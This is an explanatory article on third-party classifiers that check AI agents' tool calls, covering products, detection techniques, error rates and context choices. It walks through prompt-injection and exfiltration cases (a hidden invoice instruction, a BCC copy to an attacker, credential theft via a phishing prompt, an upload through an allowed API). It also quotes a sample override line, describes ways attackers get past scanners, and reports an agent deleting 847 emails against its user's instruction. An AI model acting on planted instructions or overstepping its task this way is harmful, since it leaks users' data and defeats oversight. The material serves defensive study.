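# Third-party security verdicts for AI agents: what they can check and how far to trust them

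## What a verdict service does while an agent works

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, together with the software that runs it. The tools search files, send email, run commands, fetch web pages or change records in a company's systems. Several security companies now sell products that check these steps. Before the agent acts, or after a tool has fetched something for it to read, the surrounding software sends a description of the step to an outside program called a classifier. The classifier returns a verdict: allow the step, block it or, in some products, ask a person. The product is a third-party verdict service if neither the agent's maker nor its deployer runs it. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and answers for what it does.

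### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text, so an agent needs software that turns some of that text into actions. *Agent Loop*, a manual page for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, describes the basic procedure. The software invokes the model, checks whether the reply contains a tool call, runs the tool if it does, and invokes the model again with the result. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

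Suppose a user asks an agent to check whether a customer's last invoice is overdue and, if so, to write to the customer. The model first replies with a tool call, a request to run a search tool with certain inputs, such as the customer's name. The software runs the search and adds the tool result, the text of the invoice, to the conversation. The model then processes the conversation again, including the invoice, and may reply with a request to send an email. Once the email tool reports success, the model writes a closing message to the user. A longer task may take dozens of such rounds.

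The model only requests tool calls, and other software runs them. Some agent makers let third-party software step in between the request and the execution. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents "hooks" that can intercept, modify or block a tool call before it runs. A verdict service attaches at this point, or after the tool has run and before the model receives the result.

The loop also has a weakness, because a stranger's email reaches the model in the same stream of text as the user's request. GitHub's *The agent loop* explains that, on every round, the model in the company's command-line agent receives the full conversation so far: the standing instructions, the user's message and all earlier tool calls and results.

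### Prompt injection, and harm without an attacker

Prompt injection exploits that mixture. An attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's task. Security researchers at Microsoft describe a finance agent that processes every message arriving in an invoice mailbox and can update customer records, send confirmations by email and search a knowledge base. An outsider sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden text that tells the agent to search the knowledge base for unrelated sensitive information and email the findings to the outsider. In another of their scenarios, an employee plants instructions in a shared document. An agent summarising the document follows them, opens a file of transactions that it is allowed to see but the employee is not, and tries to email the contents to an outside domain.

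The agent in these scenarios has permission for every step, including reading the file and sending email, so a system that checks only permissions finds nothing wrong. This is the researchers' main argument for inspecting each action just before it happens. Microsoft wrote the scenarios to illustrate its own product, basing them on techniques its researchers had observed or saw emerging. It does not report how often the product catches such attempts.

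An agent can also do damage without an attacker, by going further than its user asked. Gen Digital's *Introducing Sage* (2026), the launch announcement of a consumer product, lists typical missteps: agents try to install nonexistent software packages whose names the model made up, send credentials where they do not belong, and download and run programs from the internet because the task seemed to call for it. Gen Digital, the parent company of Norton and Avast, presents these as general tendencies and gives no documented case.

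Prompt injection puts hostile text somewhere in the conversation, and a classifier can look for it. When an agent oversteps on its own, there is no such text, only an action that goes beyond the request. To recognise that, a classifier needs the request as input.

### One exchange from start to finish

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's platform for organisations to build their own agents with little programming. A customer can connect an outside system that the agent consults each time it is about to run a tool. Microsoft publishes the message format, with a worked example, for developers building such a system.

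In the example a user asks the agent to send an email to the customer. The agent asks which customer, and the user names John Doe. A lookup tool returns the address customer@foobar.com. The agent then plans to call an email tool with two inputs: the customer's address in the "to" field, and hacker@evil.com in the BCC field, which sends a copy that the other recipient cannot see. Before the email tool runs, Copilot Studio sends the outside service a request with four parts:

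- the context: the user's message, the recent chat, the output of the lookup tool, and the agent's stated reason for choosing the email tool ("User wants to notify customer");
- the definition of the tool, with its name, its purpose and the inputs it accepts;
- the input values, including the address in the BCC field;
- identifiers for the agent, the user, the organisation, the conversation and the current step of the plan.

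The reply has one mandatory field, blockAction, which is either true or false. In the example it is true, and the service adds three optional items: a numeric reason code, a one-sentence explanation that the BCC field holds a noncompliant address, and a diagnostic note that repeats the field and the address. To approve the email, the service would have needed to return only blockAction with the value false.

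If the service allows the call, the email goes out and the user notices nothing. If it blocks the call, the agent immediately stops processing and tells the user that it has blocked their message, according to Microsoft's guide for administrators. That notice could confuse the user in this example, whose own message was harmless. If the service doesn't reply within one second, Copilot Studio goes ahead with the call unless an administrator has chosen otherwise.

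Nothing in the request explains where the BCC address came from. Neither the user nor the lookup tool supplied it, so it could have come from planted text that the agent read earlier or from a model error. The service does not need to settle this, because it judges only whether this email should go to these recipients. It could refuse for two reasons: the address may not be on the organisation's approved list, and it appears nowhere in the conversation. The word "noncompliant" in the reply suggests that the service applied a rule about addresses. The verdict covers only this step, so even after an approval, the agent consults the service again before its next tool call.

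### Who supplies the verdicts

Several enterprise security firms have built services for the Copilot Studio interface. CrowdStrike offers AIDR (AI Detection and Response), and its setup guide is *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*. Zenity sells another service, aimed at data theft, prompt injection and careless handling of passwords and keys. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* describes the company's product as "an independent security layer" alongside Copilot Studio's existing safeguards. All receive their data through the same interface, though CrowdStrike, for one, analyses only the tool's name and inputs.

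Microsoft Defender plugs into the interface too. When it finds a step suspicious, it blocks the tool call, notifies the user and raises an alert for the security team, according to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*. On Copilot Studio, Defender is not strictly a third party, because Microsoft also makes the platform and its built-in protection against prompt injection. Defender is still a separate check and may be a good one, but a deployer who wants a second opinion from a company with other data and other commercial interests needs a different provider. Microsoft also lets deployers use a monitoring system they build in-house, but that is not a third party either, because it belongs to the deployer.

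A deployer whose agent runs on no such platform can use a general API, which any program can call over the network. Datadog's *HTTP API* documents one for the company's AI Guard. The deployer's code sends the conversation so far, and AI Guard evaluates the last message in the context of the earlier ones. Copilot Studio consults its outside service only before a tool runs, but AI Guard can check a user's prompt, a tool call or a tool result, so the deployer can have a web page checked before the model receives it. One of Datadog's samples ends with a fetched page whose entire text is an order to forget all instructions and delete the file system. AI Guard returns ALLOW or DENY, a reason in plain language, and confidence scores for the categories of attack. When used this way, it doesn't block anything itself, so the deployer's code has to read the reply and act on it.

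Consumer antivirus firms sell software that an individual installs on the computer where an agent runs. Gen Digital released Sage as open-source software in February 2026, and Avast includes it in Avast One for Windows under the name AI Agent Protection. Sage checks what Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw (two coding tools and a general-purpose agent) are about to do, and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". If the verdict is "ask", the action pauses until the user approves or rejects it.

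Bitdefender has a competing product, AI Guardian, whose free test version received press coverage in October 2026 (Udinmwen, 2026, *'The agent itself has become its own entity to secure'*; FutureFive, 2026, *Bitdefender launches AI Guardian beta for Mac agents*). AI Guardian compares each action an agent attempts with a baseline of permitted tools, files and actions, and returns a verdict of allow, flag or block. Both products do much of their analysis on the user's machine and use the cloud for checks such as the reputation of a web address. "Service" is therefore a slightly loose term for them, but the company behind the verdict is still a third party to the agent.

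### What produces a verdict

Fixed rules and reputation lists are the technique that antivirus firms know best. According to its home page, Gen Digital's Sage intercepts a tool call and extracts the web addresses, commands, file paths and package names in it. It then compares these with a file of written patterns, looks up the addresses in a reputation database and checks the packages against public registries, all in parallel. A decision engine combines the results into one verdict. Avast gives examples of what this catches, such as a command that would delete the user's home directory, or a package published two hours ago whose name is one character different from a popular library's. Sage had over 200 patterns at launch. Anyone can read them, and a deployer can trace a block to the rule behind it, but a pattern catches only what its writer foresaw.

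Some services use small trained classifiers. Developers label examples of hostile and harmless text, then use them to train a model much smaller than the one that drives the agent. The model scores new text, and the service blocks whatever scores above a threshold set by the operator. Such a model can catch an attack in wording that no rule covers, provided it resembles the training examples, but it doesn't explain its scores. There is little public detail about how these products use classifiers. SourcePulse's *sage by gendigitalinc*, an entry in an independent software directory, mentions a fine-tuned machine-learning model inside Sage, but Gen Digital's home page for Sage lists only the patterns, the reputation lookups and the package checks.

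The remaining technique is to have a second language model act as judge. George and Levine, writing for Datadog, say AI Guard uses this method to determine whether an action fits the organisation's intent and policy. The service gives the judge the conversation, the proposed step and instructions about what to look for, and the judge returns a decision. This is the most flexible technique, since the judge can compare an action with the request that led to it, but it generally takes more time and computing than checking against a list of patterns. Like the agent, the judge can also be misled by instructions aimed at it in the text it examines.

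Each technique would probably handle the BCC email differently. A rule would catch it if somebody had listed the approved addresses. A small classifier trained on hostile wording would have little to detect, since an email address contains no instructions. A language model could flag that nobody in the conversation had mentioned the address. Suppliers also combine techniques, and the deployer can't tell from a bare "true" or "false" which of them produced it.

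### Counting the errors

Whether a verdict is right depends on what the deployer regards as harmful. In another of Datadog's samples, a user tells the agent to shut down the computer, the model requests the shutdown, and AI Guard returns DENY because a shutdown could disrupt availability. That verdict is sensible on a company's main server but would be a mistake for an agent that looks after disposable test machines.

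Once the deployer has decided what counts as harmful, it can count two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful item that the classifier allows, and a false block is a harmless item that it blocks. The figures below are invented examples for an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls.

| | Service blocks | Service allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls | 8 | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Harmless calls | 20 (false blocks) | 970 | 990 |
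| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the service blocks, 8 of 10, or 80%. The miss rate is the other 20%. The false-block rate is the share of harmless items that the service blocks, 20 of 990, or about 2%. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, 10 of 1,000, or 1%. A verdict of "ask" belongs in neither column until the person answers, so a deployer who tests a three-way product needs a third column.

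Although the service detects 80% of harmful calls, only 8 of the 28 blocks in the table (under 30%) stopped one. The allow verdicts look better, since only 2 of the 972 allowed calls (about 0.2%) are harmful, compared with 1% of calls before the check.

Both results depend heavily on the base rate, which varies with what the deployer submits. Gen Digital found around 400 malicious extensions on ClawHub, a public registry of add-ons for agents, and said they made up 12% of the extensions there at the time. If the service in the table checked 1,000 extensions from such a registry with the same detection and false-block rates, it would block 96 of the 120 malicious ones and about 18 harmless ones, so 84% of its blocks would be justified. It would also let 24 malicious extensions through, roughly one in every 37 it allowed.

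Bitdefender cites research in which attempts to manipulate 20 agents through poisoned tools succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. That figure is the share of attacks that got past the agents, so a deployer cannot infer from it how many of the tools an ordinary agent encounters are hostile.

Even a low false-block rate adds up over a long task. If the service wrongly blocks 2% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, a task of twenty harmless calls has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block. On Copilot Studio, where a block halts the agent, that would interrupt about a third of such tasks.

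### The deployer's tasks, in order

The deployer first chooses which tool calls, which tool results and how much of the surrounding conversation to submit. This choice limits what the classifier can detect and determines what data leaves the organisation. Microsoft warns its customers that an outside provider may process and store their data in another region. The deployer then connects the service to the agent and decides what the agent should do when no verdict arrives.

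Once the service is connected, the deployer can test it on the agent's own kind of work and fill a table like the one above with real counts. Those counts describe only the items in the test. An attacker who can see which attempts fail will change the next one, so the deployer has to allow for a lower detection rate against such an attacker. The remaining step is to combine the external verdict with the agent's other protections: the model's trained resistance, any classifier its maker builds in, human approval, and hard limits that hold whatever a classifier decides, such as a sandbox or withheld credentials.

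## Choosing what to submit, and what a classifier can judge from it

The deployer first decides what to submit and when. A classifier given only a command may recognise that the command would wipe a disk, but it cannot determine whether the user asked for that.

### Four points at which to ask for a verdict

The software around an agent can request a verdict when someone installs a component, the user sends a message, the model requests a tool call, or a tool returns a result.

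Components include tools, plugins and skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a particular job, sometimes with scripts for the agent to run. A check at installation can keep a malicious component off the machine before it has access to any task or password, but installation may happen earlier than the deployer thinks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes flaws in the coding agent Claude Code that let a stranger's code run before the user agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review it, and the project's settings file contained a hook, a command that runs automatically at a set moment. Claude Code read the settings as it started, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so the hook ran. Anthropic has since changed the order, but a deployer should still treat opening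 an unfamiliar project as an installation.

A check on the user's message can stop a forbidden request, or a prompt that the user has copied from a stranger. The agent has done nothing for the task yet, so a block prevents all of the harm. But the message gives the classifier very little evidence, because "summarise today's email" is a harmless request whatever the emails contain. CrowdStrike points out that on Copilot Studio, the model already has the prompt by the time the outside service receives anything. Some agents start without a user. If an agent starts whenever an invoice arrives, its first message comes from a stranger, and the deployer should check it as strictly as a tool result.

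The tool call is the last point where a verdict can prevent an action. By then the model may have read hostile text, and earlier calls have already taken effect. A block stops only that action. Any hostile text stays in the conversation, so an agent that continues after a block may attempt the same thing another way. The check also covers only what the call contains. If a command downloads and runs a program, the call does not include the program's contents.

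A check on the tool result can keep planted instructions from reaching the model. The tool has already run by then, so the check is too late to stop a payment, though this matters little for a file search. Inspecting results live adds delay and misses some attacks, but Anthropic recommends it because once a poisoned result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

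OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) is more doubtful about filters that sort incoming text into malicious and ordinary, and reports that they usually miss fully developed attacks. Its example is an email that reads like a routine follow-up about a restructuring and asks the reader's assistant to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time with one user prompt. Catching it would require knowing that the company has no such system, and OpenAI compares this task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The article gives no miss rate for the filters. A deployer whose agent both reads strangers' text and acts on it has good reason to check both results and calls, since a planted instruction that looks ordinary may still lead to a conspicuous action.

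### Questions that the item itself can answer

Some questions have the same answer in every conversation. For example, a web address that hosts malware is dangerous no matter who asked for the page. Sage, the Gen Digital tool that Avast ships as AI Agent Protection, mostly deals with questions of this kind and, according to Avast, divides them among its layers.

The written rules work even offline. Besides destructive commands, they check for commands that open a hidden connection through which an outsider can control the computer, and for exposed passwords and API keys (the secret codes programs use to log in to online services). Keys from Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and GitHub follow recognisable patterns, so a rule can find one without information about the task. Gen Digital also lists rules for commands disguised by encoding, changes that would make a program restart by itself later, and attempts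 to switch Sage off.

Looking up a web address gives the agent information that its model lacks, because the spelling of an unfamiliar address doesn't reveal whether it served malware yesterday. But the lookup depends on Avast's records of malware, phishing and scam sites, which may not include an address that an attacker set up this morning.

Sage's package checks combine several weaker clues. They look up in public registries whether a software package exists and how old it is, and compare the file's hash with a reputation database. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if the file changes. The fact that a package exists is little evidence that it is safe. Křoustek (2026), in *Gen Agent Trust Hub Introduces Agent Detection and Response*, explains that attackers watch for package names that language models make up, then register malware under those names.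 A very new package whose name nearly matches that of another package is much more suspicious, although it could still be legitimate.

When the agent uses a plugin, Sage similarly compares the plugin's fingerprint, a code of the same kind, with Avast's cloud records. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source tool Sage puts a security layer between AI agents*, Sage also scans the other installed plugins at the start of each session.

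Each layer gives its signal a confidence score. A confirmed threat leads to "deny" and a suspicious item to "ask". Users can change how readily Sage flags an action by choosing among three sensitivity settings.

For all these checks, the deployer needs to submit only the item, so they expose little private data. But not every product that returns a verdict performs them. One example is Llama Guard, a widely used content moderation model. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper that introduces its own checker, Llama Guard's verdict on a disk-wiping command depends on the surrounding text and doesn't take into account that the action is irreversible. A deployer should therefore find out whether a service examines actions or only looks for harmful language.

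### Questions that need context

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile an invoice, and the agent requests a payment to the right vendor for the right amount. Nothing in the payment looks wrong, but the user authorised only a review. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) uses this example to distinguish unsafe tool use from harmful content, which a reader can recognise from the message itself.

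In one test, three openly available guard models (classifiers trained to label text safe or unsafe) scored pairs of agent records, one safe and one unsafe. The records in each tool-use pair had identical messages and the same final action, and differed only in how much information the called tool's definition contained. Guessing would give the unsafe record the higher risk score half the time, and none of the three models did better. On pairs that differed in harmful content, all three ranked more than 70% correctly.

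The guards had received the evidence they needed. Jiao and Anderson could rank up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly from the models' internal states, although the guards' outputs did not reflect the difference. A customer of an external service sees only the output. Sending the right context is necessary, but a deployer still has to test whether the classifier uses it.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolates the question of authorisation. Each scenario keeps the operation the same, including the amount and recipient, and changes only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund might fall under an active delegation in one version and a revoked one in another. Half the versions are permitted, so a guard that always allows or always blocks is wrong half the time.

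Their main test had 160 versions, 80 lawful and 80 forbidden. Qwen3Guard, which sorts text into a fixed set of content-safety categories, allowed every lawful request and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard received the policy and the evidence and judged all 160 correctly. Five other configurations also received both but made mistakes; one, built on Nemotron, allowed 58 forbidden requests.

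Perfect scores on this test did not guarantee good results elsewhere. On a further 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control policies, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, but Safeguard wrongly refused 174 of 767 lawful requests. The researchers also included the relevant permission in the classifier's input every time. In a real organisation, the permission may be in a manager's email or a separate system and never reach the verdict service.

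Some context comes from outside the conversation. Whether a recipient is internal depends on which domains the organisation owns, and whether a payment is too large depends on its spending rules. The deployer can write these facts into the service's policy and keep them up to date, which is more reliable than hoping they come up in a chat.

### How much context to send

The user's request is the most valuable piece of context. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,897 tool calls from agents whose instructions set explicit limits. Five professionals labelled each call as inside or outside those limits, and 7.7% fell outside. The study then had eight language models judge the same calls with different amounts of context.

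When the judges received only a general policy and the proposed call, their median detection rate was 0.5%. When they also received the user's request, their detection rates ranged from 60% to 94%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate, but only 39% of the calls it rejected were real violations.

Adding the history of earlier tool calls raised GLM-5.2's detection rate from 79% to 87% but lowered the rates of most other judges, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 falling from 81% to 43%. For GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8, sending the full record cost more than four times as much as sending the request alone. Each combination ran only once, on one specialised kind of work, so another deployer may get quite different numbers, but the benefit of including the request is too large to attribute to chance. The five professionals disagreed on 11.9% of the calls even with the full record, so some calls are hard for anyone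 to judge.

Sending more context also means sending more private data. To judge whether an agent may email a contract, a service might receive the contract, the discussion about it and the names of everyone involved. The deployer has to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies giving that data to an outside company.

Earlier tool results may also carry an attacker's text to the judge, which is a security risk. Caldwell and colleagues point out this risk but did not measure it, so their results for judges given long histories may be too optimistic for an agent under attack.

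*Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends keeping the judge's input narrow by using a separate guard that receives only the user's raw message and one yes-or-no question, such as whether the user has confirmed this particular action. Planted text in a tool result cannot mislead a guard that never receives it. This argument rests on the guard's design, and the narrow input has a drawback. In the email to John Doe, the user typed neither the customer's address nor the attacker's, so a guard that saw only the user's messages could not tell which of the two a lookup had supplied.

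A label showing where each value came from could fill this gap without passing on whole documents. In *ToolFence* (2026), software outside the model labels each input of a tool call as coming from the user's request, a named tool or the model. The judge receives these labels and the user's authenticated request, and is instructed to treat a value as authorised if the user asked the agent to obtain it from that source. John Doe's address would be labelled as coming from the lookup tool, but the BCC address would presumably be labelled as coming from the model, since neither the user nor the tool had supplied it.

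Such labels are useful evidence, but they are not enough to determine whether an action is authorised. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested the effect of taking a value needed for an authorised action from a legitimate tool result instead of the user's request. In all 24 matched cases, both scoring methods rated the same action as more like an attack when the value came from the tool. On average, this harmless change moved the scores more than replacing the action with an unauthorised one did. A service that distrusts every value from a tool would block a lot of ordinary work, because much of what agents do is look things up.

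### Suppliers read different parts of the same request

On Copilot Studio, the deployer has less control over context because Microsoft sets the format of the request and each supplier decides which parts to analyse. CrowdStrike's AIDR analyses only the tool's name and inputs, although it also receives the user's message, the chat history and earlier tool results. It never receives the result of the call it is judging.

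Zenity lists the user's prompt, the chat history, the results of earlier tool calls and the agent's stated reason among the data it evaluates. Palo Alto Networks says its product receives the planned action, the prompts, the chat history and details about the conversation. A classifier may receive a field without using it, as CrowdStrike's case shows.

For the BCC email, CrowdStrike's service could apply a rule about approved domains, but it could not detect that the address appears nowhere in the conversation. Zenity has the data needed to detect this, though its setup guide does not show that the product would.

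CrowdStrike's narrow reading has one security benefit, since text planted in an earlier tool result cannot influence an analysis that ignores it. It does not bring a similar privacy benefit, because CrowdStrike still logs the latest user message and the conversation history along with the tool inputs, unless the deployer restricts logging.

A supplier may not receive the full context, even if it reads everything it is sent. In Microsoft's specification, the user's message and the tool definition are mandatory, while the chat history, the earlier tool results and the agent's reason are optional. The history also covers only recent messages, so an instruction from the start of a long session may be missing.

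Křoustek describes a case in which Meta's director of alignment had told her OpenClaw agent to ask for confirmation before doing anything to her email. When the session grew long, the agent's software compressed its memory and dropped the instruction, and the agent deleted 847 emails. A verdict service that received only the recent messages would also have lacked the instruction, so lasting restrictions like this belong in the service's policy as well as in the chat.

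Křoustek, who works for Sage's maker, argues more broadly that a remote service receives isolated events, while software on the user's machine has the whole session. This is too sweeping, since Copilot Studio can send history and Datadog's API accepts the conversation so far. Where the software runs matters less than which fields the classifier analyses and how far back they go, and a deployer can ask any supplier about both.

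### Sequences and missing facts

Steps that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. An agent may have good reason to read a file of passwords while setting up a program, or to send data to an outside address, but if it reads the file and then sends data out, it may be leaking the passwords. Superagent, another security supplier, gives the example of a rule that a customer can create to raise an alert when an agent reads a `.env` file, which often contains passwords and keys, and then sends data to an external address.

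Such a rule works only if the service keeps a record of earlier steps or receives one with each request. Even then, it cannot show that the data sent out came from the file. The example specifies a high-severity alert without a block, which makes sense because an honest developer's agent could do both in one afternoon.

Training can help a classifier judge a step using the steps before it. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard on pairs of agent records with the same history but different actions at the risky step. On two test suites, the guard reduced the average success rate of attacks by 77.3% compared with no guard, while the agents' average usefulness fell by 2.8 points. These are the developers' own results for a research model, and they depend on the guard receiving the history.

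Sometimes the record lacks the decisive fact. Anthropic describes two such cases involving its own agents. In February 2026, during a controlled security exercise, a researcher sent an Anthropic employee a friendly email asking them to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials file, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The researcher ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent out the credentials in 24 of them.

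A check for prompt injection had little to find, because the instruction had come from the user. A judge comparing the action with the user's request would have found that they matched. Nothing sent to a classifier would have shown that someone had deceived the employee.

A fixed rule about reading credential files might have worked better, because it applies no matter who gave the instruction. Gen Digital lists such reads among the things Sage detects. But the rule might still not have protected the credentials. An "ask" verdict would have sent the decision to the employee who had just requested the action, and a later check on the outgoing data could have missed the key because encoding would have hidden its usual format.

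Anthropic concludes that only hard limits on the agent's environment work in this situation. If the agent cannot open the credentials file, it has no credentials to send. If the network blocks connections to unapproved addresses, the agent cannot send the data out even after reading it.

The other case shows that a hard limit can have a gap. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in an isolated environment that can connect to only a short list of addresses. One of these is Anthropic's API, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account through Anthropic's API. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination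 was on the list.

A classifier examining the upload would have found a reputable destination and a normal function of the service. The key belonged to the wrong account, but neither the address nor the content of the files showed that. Anthropic fixed the problem with a filter that accepts only the key issued to that session. It placed the filter inside the isolated environment because only software there could determine where a request came from.

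Anthropic says that in both cases there was nothing unusual for its classifiers or the model's training to catch. This is more convincing for the phishing exercise than for the Cowork case, where the file contained hidden instructions. A check on the file before the model read it might have found them. Limiting outgoing connections is still the more dependable fix, since it does not depend on recognising the instructions.

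InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* says the case shows that approving a domain gives the agent access to every function reachable through it. A deployer who approves a file-sharing site also approves uploads to any stranger's account there, unless another limit prevents them. Limiting the agent's tools can reduce the damage further. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete its records, and OpenAI gives the example of a customer-service system that caps the refunds an agent can issue.

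### Why approval at installation expires

A scan also can't cover what a component will do later. The ClawHub registry scans each skill with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub automatically approves skills that receive a "benign" verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scans daily in case a clean skill turns malicious. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that the maintainers also warn that scanning is "not a silver bullet", because a well-hidden prompt injection may get through.

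Scanners disagree widely even about the current version of a skill. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found that scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. They also compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

Many of the alerts appear to be false. The researchers took 2,887 cases that two of their scanners had flagged and examined the software project around each skill. A skill that handles passwords, for example, looks less alarming inside a well-documented password manager than it does by itself. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. No independent list of malicious skills exists to check this result against, and a careful attacker could build a convincing project around a bad skill. The sample also left out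 ClawHub, where skills come without such a project, so the result does not refute Gen Digital's count of malicious extensions there.

Some skills are hard to classify even with more information. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) notes that whether a tool for security testing counts as malicious depends on who is using it and why. It also describes how a harmless-looking skill can get around a scan at installation by telling the agent to download a malicious one. The scanner can correctly approve the first skill without ever examining the second.

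Control of a component's source can also pass to someone else. Two of the marketplaces that Holzbauer and colleagues studied do not store the skills they list, and their installation tools fetch them from GitHub. If a developer renames their GitHub account, a stranger may be able to register the old name and put different files at the same address. The researchers found 121 skills exposed to this kind of takeover, including one with 2,032 recorded downloads.

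A remote tool can change even if its address stays the same. Many agents connect to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *MCP-38* (2026) warns that MCP gives an agent's software no built-in way to verify that a tool server has not changed since the deployer approved it. An attacker who breaks into the server could add instructions to a tool's description weeks after a security review. The server may also load its code from another site, where an attacker can replace it.

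If a component runs on the deployer's own machine, the deployer can keep a copy of the approved version, record its hash and require a new approval for any change. For a remote server, the deployer can record the hash of each tool's description, but this does not reveal changes to the tool's code. Anthropic advises treating remote tools from outside its reviewed directory as untrusted and trying them on fake data first.

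Even a component that never changes can deliver hostile content. A connector to GitHub may pass every malware check and then fetch a project description containing planted instructions. Approval at installation covers only the connector's code, so the deployer still needs to check what the connector returns.

### Which evidence each question needs

The table lists common questions with the evidence needed to answer each. If an external classifier cannot have that evidence, the deployer needs a hard limit or a person with independent knowledge.

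| Question | Evidence needed | Can an external classifier have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this address, file or package a known threat? | The item and up-to-date reputation records | Yes, if the records already include the threat |
| Would this command wipe a disk or expose a key? | The full text of the command | Usually, unless the command is heavily disguised or fetches its instructions elsewhere |
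| Does this document contain planted instructions? | The text, before the model reads it | Yes, but a plausible request may also require facts about the organisation |
| Did the user authorise this action? | The user's request, any earlier restrictions, the tool's definition and the inputs | Yes, if the deployer sends them and the supplier analyses them |
| Is this recipient internal? | A list of the organisation's domains | Yes, once the deployer supplies the list |
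| Do several harmless steps add up to a leak? | A record of the earlier steps and what data moved between them | In part, if the service stores or receives the record |
| Has someone deceived the user? | How the user came by the instruction | Rarely |
| Who controls the account receiving this upload? | Which account the key belongs to | Only if the software that issues the session's keys supplies this |
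| Will this component stay as safe as it is today? | Its future code, and everything it will load or fetch | No, though comparing hashes can reveal some changes |

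## Connecting the service: answers, delays and failures

Once the deployer has decided what to submit, the software around the agent has to send it, read the reply and act on it. Mistakes in these steps can undo the benefit of a good classifier. In several products, a missing setting or a late reply lets the tool call go ahead, which looks the same to the user as a genuine approval.

### Forms of answer

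Copilot Studio accepts only a yes or a no to the whole tool call, so a supplier whose product can do more has to simplify its answer. CrowdStrike lets customers write rules that alter data instead of blocking it. On Copilot Studio, such a rule only generates a report, and the call goes ahead with the data unchanged. A customer who counted on the rule to mask account numbers would have to change it to block the call.

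A three-way answer adds "ask", which helps only if the agent's software can pause and ask someone. In *Support authoritative `allow`, `deny`, and `ask` verdicts from hooks*, a July 2026 thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, ragnoroct complained that Cursor accepted all three answers from a hook that runs before a tool, but only "deny" had much effect. A reply confirmed this and mentioned an open bug ticket. Cursor may have fixed the bug since, but a deployer who connects a three-way product should test whether the agent waits, using an action that is sure to produce "ask".

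Some services also return a score between 0 and 1. Datadog, for example, can return an overall threat score besides its scores for categories of attack, so a deployer can block payments at a lower score than file searches. The score is not necessarily the probability that an item is harmful, which depends on the base rate in the deployer's own traffic. The best threshold may also differ between attacks. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built a small prompt filter that blocks at a score of 0.25 by default, but they had to lower the threshold to 0.03 for one family of disguised prompts.

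### Reading Datadog's reply

Datadog's general API leaves enforcement to the deployer's code, which has to interpret the reply. If the `action` field is ALLOW, the code runs the tool. If it is DENY, the code has to check a second field, `is_blocking_enabled`. If that field is true, the code should stop the request. If it is false, the deployer's policy is in monitor-only mode, and Datadog tells deployers to let the request proceed.

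Monitor-only is the default, according to Datadog's product overview page, *AI Guard*, so a deployer who connects the service and changes nothing else will collect DENY verdicts while every call goes through. This is a sensible way to begin, but somebody has to remember to turn on blocking later. AI Guard also applies the default policy to requests that don't include the service and environment they come from, so an agent whose own policy blocks can still get a monitor-only reply.

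Datadog also offers an SDK, a code library that handles the exchange for the deployer. In blocking mode, the library raises an error when the verdict is DENY. The deployer's code has to catch the error and return a safe response. Otherwise the agent crashes, although this still stops the action.

Datadog warns about the reason in its replies: "Don't pass `reason` back to the model or the end user." It doesn't explain why, but there are good grounds for the warning. If planted text is steering the model, an explanation of the block hints at what to change before trying again. The end user may also be the attacker, and could work out the classifier's limits from a few explanations. Datadog's list of attacks includes rewording a refused request and probing for detection limits. A reason can also repeat hostile text. In Microsoft's BCC example, the diagnostic note contained the attacker's address,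 and a longer quotation could carry the planted instructions back into the conversation.

Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the manual for connecting outside checks to Claude Code, describes the opposite practice, in which Claude Code shows the model the reason when a hook denies a tool call. An agent that has made an honest mistake can then look for a safer command, whereas one told only that the call failed may repeat it. But the reason in Anthropic's example, "Destructive command blocked by hook", is a fixed sentence that the deployer wrote, and it contains nothing from an attacker and reveals little.

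A deployer can get most of both benefits by giving the model a fixed message of this kind and logging the service's full reason. By default, the plugin described in Strands Agents' *Datadog AI Guard* leaves the reason out of the message about a blocked call, but the developer can choose to include it.

### Enforcing the verdict outside the model

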